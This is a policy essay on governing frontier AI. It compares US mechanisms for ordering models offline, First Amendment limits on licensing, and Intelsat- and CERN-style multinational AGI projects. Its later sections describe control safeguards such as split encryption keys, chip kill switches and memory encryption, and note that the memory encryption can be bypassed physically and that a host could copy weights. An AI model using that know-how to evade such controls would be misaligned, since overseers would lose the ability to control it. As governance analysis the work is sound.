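OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could not block their release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) says this makes "mandatory" closer to "advisory". The table compares the blueprint with the June order, the Kill Switch Act and what the Center for American Progress wants.

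| | June order against Anthropic | AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes, in effect | Yes, after an incident | No | Yes, temporarily |
| Disclosure | Letter to the company | Report to Congress and notice to users | Developer publishes the findings and its response | Mandatory |
| Court review | Limited | Yes, for the developer | No stop order to review | Yes |
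| Time limit | None | None | Deadline for the evaluation | Only a temporary restriction |
| Congressional override | None | None | None | Possibly |

Disclosure requirements are the easiest part of such a law to write. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to publish draft regulations and take comments before making them final, so companies would know the rules. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to report each order to Congress but sets no deadline, so a report could come a year after the order, when it would be of little use to a company whose model is offline.

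Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge an order in court, but its model could stay offline for months before a ruling. If the secretary had issued such an order on 12 June, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to ask him to reconsider. He would have had five days to answer, and silence would have counted as a refusal. The company could also have petitioned the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Meanwhile, the model would have stayed offline unless the court intervened. The bill sets no deadline for a ruling, and the same court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's Pentagon case.

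Customers would be worse off because only the developer may use this procedure. Legion LegalTech, the start-up that challenged the June order, would have had to hope that Anthropic sued. Foreign users would be in the same position.

The Kill Switch Act's biggest gap is that its orders don't expire. An order ends only if someone wins in court or persuades the secretary to lift it, however old the evidence is. OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite default, letting the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline. Khan objects that this removes the safeguard just when CAISI is overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. She is right about the danger, and allowing only one extension would also stop officials from renewing a shutdown order indefinitely.

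A congressional override would be a limited check on presidential orders that take AI models offline. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. The president could therefore veto an override, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to overturn the veto. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to overturn the veto. Letting each order lapse after a few weeks unless Congress votes to continue it would work better. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a model offline, and opponents of the order would not need a two-thirds majority to end it.

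### First Amendment limits on licensing

An approval law could still fail in court because the First Amendment restricts licences for speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think courts are likely to protect training algorithms as speech, since engineers write and discuss them much like other text. A model's weights probably aren't protected, because they are machine instructions that nobody can read as an argument. Its answers probably are protected when a person uses the model to express something.

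This distinction comes partly from a 1990s case about export licences. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He argued that the program was part of his academic work, and the courts sided with him. But the appeals court's decision is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled when software counts as speech.

If courts do treat a model as speech, a rule that requires approval before release is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive if it had the following safeguards:

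- clear standards for approval and refusal
- prompt decisions
- access to judicial review
- a requirement that the government justify a refusal

The unpublished framework would probably fail this test if a court treated it as a licence, because developers have no public standard to rely on and the executive order gives them no right to a prompt answer or a hearing. The government would reply that a voluntary scheme restrains nobody. That defence would not always succeed, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1963 against a Rhode Island commission that had pressured booksellers with supposedly voluntary advice. But a developer would have to sue and prove that officials had coerced it, and OpenAI chose to cooperate.

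The safeguards may be unnecessary if a law regulates only what a model can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses. Courts would ask whether the rule is substantially related to an important government interest, and preventing serious hacking should count as such an interest. Rules about the content of answers face a much harder test. The government could probably defend a ban on instructions for biological weapons, because the Supreme Court has allowed some limits on speech for national security. It would have little chance of defending a secret demand to make a chatbot less "woke", which the Center for American Progress fears could become a condition of release.

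Winter and Bullock want agencies to adapt their rules quickly, but courts want standards clear enough to stop officials from favouring some speakers over others. Mark and Scher expect courts to also require new legislation before an agency can run an approval system. Congress could provide both flexibility and clear standards by defining the harm and the burden of proof itself and letting an agency update the technical tests.

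### If officials are slow to obey

American officials have obeyed major court rulings but have often been slow or uncooperative in smaller cases. This behavior matters less for AI models than for immigration detention, where a detainee stays in custody until an official releases him, even if a judge has ordered it. A developer that wins in court can switch its model back on without waiting for officials, and the government would have to take a new step to stop it.

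Clauses that work without an official's cooperation are therefore the most valuable. An expiry date is the best example, since the developer can resume service when the period ends. Reports to Congress and duties to reconsider depend on officials obeying the law, so they are weakest when the executive is least willing to do so.

It also matters who has to go to court first. Breaking an export order can lead to criminal charges, so Anthropic had good reason to comply in June and argue later. The penalty for defying a Kill Switch order would be a civil fine of up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A company that rich could refuse an order it thought unlawful and make the government sue to enforce it. Unfortunately, an equally rich but reckless company could do the same when its model was dangerous. A start-up could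 not afford to risk the fines.

A new statute would do much less good if officials could keep using the old ones. The Kill Switch Act would not stop Commerce from issuing another export order when the Act's conditions are not met. Similarly, the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and one designation survived after a judge set the other aside. Congress would need to make the new procedure the only way to take a model offline for safety reasons, or apply the same limits to every such order, as the Center for American Progress proposes.

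Even that would not cover informal pressure. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because of a request, so a judge had no order to strike down. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) points readers to an analysis of Trump's order titled "AI Governance by Phone Call". A legal right to release a model after a fixed period would make it easier for developers to refuse such requests. Congress could also require officials to put any request for a delay in writing and publish it within a few weeks. OpenAI announced the June request itself, but a company that depended more on government contracts might not have.

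## Sharing control of an AI project among several countries

A law that limits the president's power over AI depends on American courts and officials to carry it out, and a later Congress can repeal it. Foreign governments would have a more direct check if they owned part of an AI project and voted on its decisions. Most proposals for shared control in 2025 and 2026 borrow from either the satellite organisation Intelsat or the European physics laboratory CERN.

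### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite network alone, but it decided to share one, mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and gain influence in developing countries. In August 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats this as evidence that a leading country may share control of a valuable technology even when its allies have little power to make it do so.

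Members of the global commercial satellite system owned its satellites in proportion to what they paid, and their votes matched their shares. The first shares were based on estimates of international telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. The treaty's annex, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

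The United States could win routine votes alone. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the winning side needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. For some early contracts, budgets and launches, this margin fell to 8.5 votes if members had not agreed within 60 days.

Suppose the United States wanted to award a large satellite contract and every European member objected. With Canada, Australia and Japan on its side, it would have had:

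61 + 3.75 + 2.75 + 2 = 69.5 votes

The contract needed 73.5 votes at first, so the Europeans could block it. After 60 days it needed only 69.5, which it would get with no votes to spare. The members other than the United States had 39 votes together, so they could never decide anything without it.

New members diluted everyone's share, but the treaty limited the newcomers' combined initial shares to 17 percent, which kept the United States just above half. In return for these terms, the United States had to agree to renegotiate them later. The permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, tied votes to use of the satellites, capped any member at 40 percent of the vote and phased out COMSAT's management.

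Under the new voting rules, reproduced in JAXA's *Article IX*, a proposal passed if either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three board members, regardless of their share of the votes, supported it. If the largest member held 40 percent of the votes, it could block the first route alone, because the others had only 60 percent. But on a board of 22, any 19 members could outvote it by the second route. The largest member therefore needed three allies to block a proposal, and at least three allies with another 27 percent of the votes to pass one.

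### An Intelsat for advanced AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) proposes a detailed plan for countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, though Forethought called the work unfinished and did not plan to take it further. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission.

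Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the main reason to involve several governments is that the first AGI project might become powerful enough to act as a world government. If one member then turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

The United States would own 52 percent, and the other founders would together own 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and outside investors could buy the last 23 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a majority, and major ones, such as releasing a model or choosing what values to train into it, would need two-thirds. The table is based on the assumption that every share carries a vote.

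| Who votes in favour | Share | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes, barely |
| United States and the outside investors | 75% | Passes | Passes on votes alone |

The last row is a problem because an authoritarian American government and a few friendly outside countries could outvote all the other founders. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions, but Forethought's draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

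Another gap in the draft is that companies may buy shares but may not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, and might be able to make major decisions alone. The founders' rule is therefore the most important check in the plan. Even with that rule, the United States would control ordinary decisions, which could include choosing the project's managers, since the list of major decisions doesn't mention that choice.

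### CERN and the middle powers

No single country dominates CERN, which began in 1954 and has 23 member states by Chatham House's count. They share machines that most of them could not afford to build alone. Each member has one vote, although richer members pay more. CERN is easier to share than frontier AI because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

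*CERN for AI*, by the International Center for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory with €30–35 billion in funding over three years, mainly to solve the scientific problem of making AI trustworthy. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) adds a design based on ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme managers wide freedom to back risky projects.

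European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has called for a CERN for AI, but the EU has mostly funded computing power. Its InvestAI plan includes €20 billion for large data centres, according to *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The think tank's *Raise the bar* argues that RAISE, a smaller EU plan for AI in science, could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

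*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls for a wider group of countries to build advanced AI together. The paper is by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Oxford, Paris and Montreal. A consortium of middle powers would not be subject to the American vote or the American police, but it would start with little computing power and would need American permission to import many new chips.

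Such a consortium might still be useful as a threat. Forethought compares it to Airbus, which France, Germany, Spain and Britain created to compete with Boeing and which now has most of the airliner market. If the allies could credibly build their own system, the United States would have more reason to offer them real votes in a joint one. But Airbus took decades to catch up, and the allies may not have that long with AI.

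### What a headquarters agreement protects

A joint project will probably ask any country that hosts its buildings for a headquarters agreement, a treaty that limits the host's authority over an international organisation on its territory. Switzerland signed one with CERN in 1955, and France has a similar agreement because the site crosses the border.

Such agreements usually bar local courts from hearing cases against the organisation without its consent, police from entering its premises without permission, and the government from seizing its property. If an AI project had these protections, a ministry could not lawfully requisition the data centre in an emergency or use a search warrant to copy the weights.

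Headquarters agreements rely on the host to keep its word. CERN has no army to stop Swiss police, who could enter its buildings within minutes. Swiss headquarters agreements also commonly let the government take precautions for national security, and a government could easily cite such a clause in a dispute over powerful AI. The host may even be able to end the agreement. Intelsat's permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), left the American headquarters agreement to set its own terms for termination and let any member leave the organisation with three months' notice.

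The United Nations had two disputes with its American host in 1988. The US government tried to close the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) mission to the UN under a new statute. A federal judge in New York blocked the closure because Congress had not clearly overridden the UN's headquarters agreement, and the government did not appeal. Later that year, the State Department refused a visa to PLO leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the General Assembly, so the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

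In the first dispute, an independent court enforced the promise. In the second, the UN could only go elsewhere, which would be much harder for an organisation with a gigawatt data centre. A headquarters agreement is therefore a poor substitute for good courts in the host country, because it may depend on those courts for enforcement.

The project's legal protection would also be weak under American law. A 1945 statute grants immunities to international organisations, but the president can withdraw them by executive order. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that immunity under the statute might not cover an organisation's commercial activities, which would include selling access to an AI model. The project would need stronger immunities in a treaty, though Congress could pass a law overriding even those in American courts.

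A drawback of immunity is that an employee or customer might have no local court to go to if the project's own managers abused their power. Members would need to set up an independent tribunal, like the one the first Intelsat agreement planned for legal disputes between its members.

### Spreading chips and splitting keys

Because a host can break its promises, Forethought wants technical safeguards too. Half the project's chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights, and unlocking them would take six of the nine founders.

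Cryptographers have known how to split a key in this way since 1979. The method, Shamir's Secret Sharing, is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three countries must be able to recover it. The system picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each country one point on it:

(1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16)

Two points are enough to draw the line and read off the key. A country with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic so that a single point gives no hint.) To require six countries, the system uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

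Splitting the key works well for stored weights, but the founders normally have to unlock the weights before the model can run. A host could then try to copy them, and if it succeeded, the split key would be useless.

Some chips can encrypt data in memory to prevent the host country from reading a model's weights. But in 2025, academic researchers bypassed such protections on widely used server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the machines, which a host government always has. Mathematicians have also found ways to compute with weights that no single party can read, but these methods are far too slow for a frontier model.

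| Safeguard | How mature it is | What the host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading chips among countries | Cloud companies already do it | Run a copied model on the chips it has |
| Splitting the key to stored weights | Mature | Copy the weights while the model runs |
| Encrypting weights in the chips' memory | On sale, but vulnerable to physical attack | Attack the chips at leisure |
| Computing with weights nobody can read | Works for small models | Very little, if it were fast enough |
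| Controls and kill switches built into chips | Still in development | Possibly block the signal or disable the switch |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists controls built into chips as something such a project should explore, so nobody should rely on them yet. A kill switch also adds a risk that a hacker or a reckless member might use it.

Political agreement may be harder to achieve than the engineering. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* acknowledges in its footnotes that the United States might not accept foreign kill switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only those. This would be a much weaker safeguard. If the United States seized the project, the other countries could deny it their half of the chips, but the United States could still run the model on its own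 half and bring in more chips from the rest of its industry.

### Objections to a joint project

Critics expect an international project to be slow. Forethought replies that the first Intelsat agreement came only two years after the American law that authorised it, because the United States negotiated with a few allies and left the hardest questions for later. The permanent terms took another four years. At the pace of the first agreement, talks that began at the end of 2026 would finish in late 2028, and Anthropic expects transformative AI by then. The project might also make decisions slowly once it was running. Forethought's proposal would partly avoid this by letting the United States win ordinary votes alone, but that would give up some of the constraint that justifies the project.

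More members also means more people who could leak secrets. Founders that already share intelligence would be easier to trust, and one heavily guarded project might be more secure than several competing companies. Intelsat members could freely use inventions from its contracts, except those related to rockets, which could also carry nuclear weapons. An AI project could similarly share its results but keep the weights secret. However, members' power over the project comes from the weights, so too much secrecy would leave smaller members dependent on their host.

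The biggest obstacle is probably that the United States would refuse to join. Forethought thinks it might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also press the country to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, since the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for it. But Forethought considers a joint project more likely if American leaders believe that AI is about to improve explosively, and it doubts that they will. Leaders who did believe this might be even less willing to share control.

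Intelsat is weak evidence about sharing control of an AI project because satellites were much less important to the military than AI may be. Its permanent treaty also exempted separate satellites that members built solely for national security. The same exemption in an AI treaty would let the Pentagon train its own frontier model instead of relying on the joint one.

Autocracies could join too. Intelsat admitted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, and later China. This did little harm, because a country with a small vote could not do much with a telephone satellite. Forethought wants democracies to govern the AI project but encourages China to invest in it, partly to give China less reason to race or steal the weights. A cap on the votes non-founders could buy would reduce the risk from autocracies without excluding them.

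A single project might also be easier for a small group to capture than several competing companies. Forethought, which published the report on AI-enabled coups, lists concentration of power among the main disadvantages of its own plan. It replies that governments afraid of one another will insist on checks. That is plausible while the members disagree, but a ban on frontier training elsewhere would leave no rival system if the checks failed. The plan's author has since become more hesitant about the idea, and now thinks that AI may improve less explosively and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make it safe.

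### How joint projects choose a site

CERN's founders picked Geneva in 1952 over sites near Copenhagen, Paris and Arnhem. Switzerland was central, neutral and used to hosting international organisations. The founders had not made elections or independent courts a formal condition for hosting the laboratory, but the canton's voters approved it in a 1953 referendum, by about 16,500 votes to 7,300.

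Intelsat's permanent treaty named Washington as its headquarters, so moving the headquarters would have required an amendment. Intersputnik, its Soviet-led rival, was more flexible, at least on paper. Its *Establishment Agreement* puts the headquarters in Moscow but lets the board move it if another committee recommends this.

Forethought would put half the chips in the United States because this would make the plan more attractive to Americans, and because electricity there is cheaper and easier to expand than in most other founding countries. It prefers democratic members, but its draft treaty sets no standard for a host's courts or elections, so a founding country could keep its data centres even if its government stopped obeying judges.

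A treaty could deal with this by requiring any host to obey an independent tribunal's rulings on disputes about the site. If the host refused, the other members could vote to put all new chips elsewhere. As the old chips became obsolete, most of the project's useful computing power might be outside the country within a few years. The other founders would have to get this clause into the treaty at the start, because adding it later would require a two-thirds vote that the United States could block.
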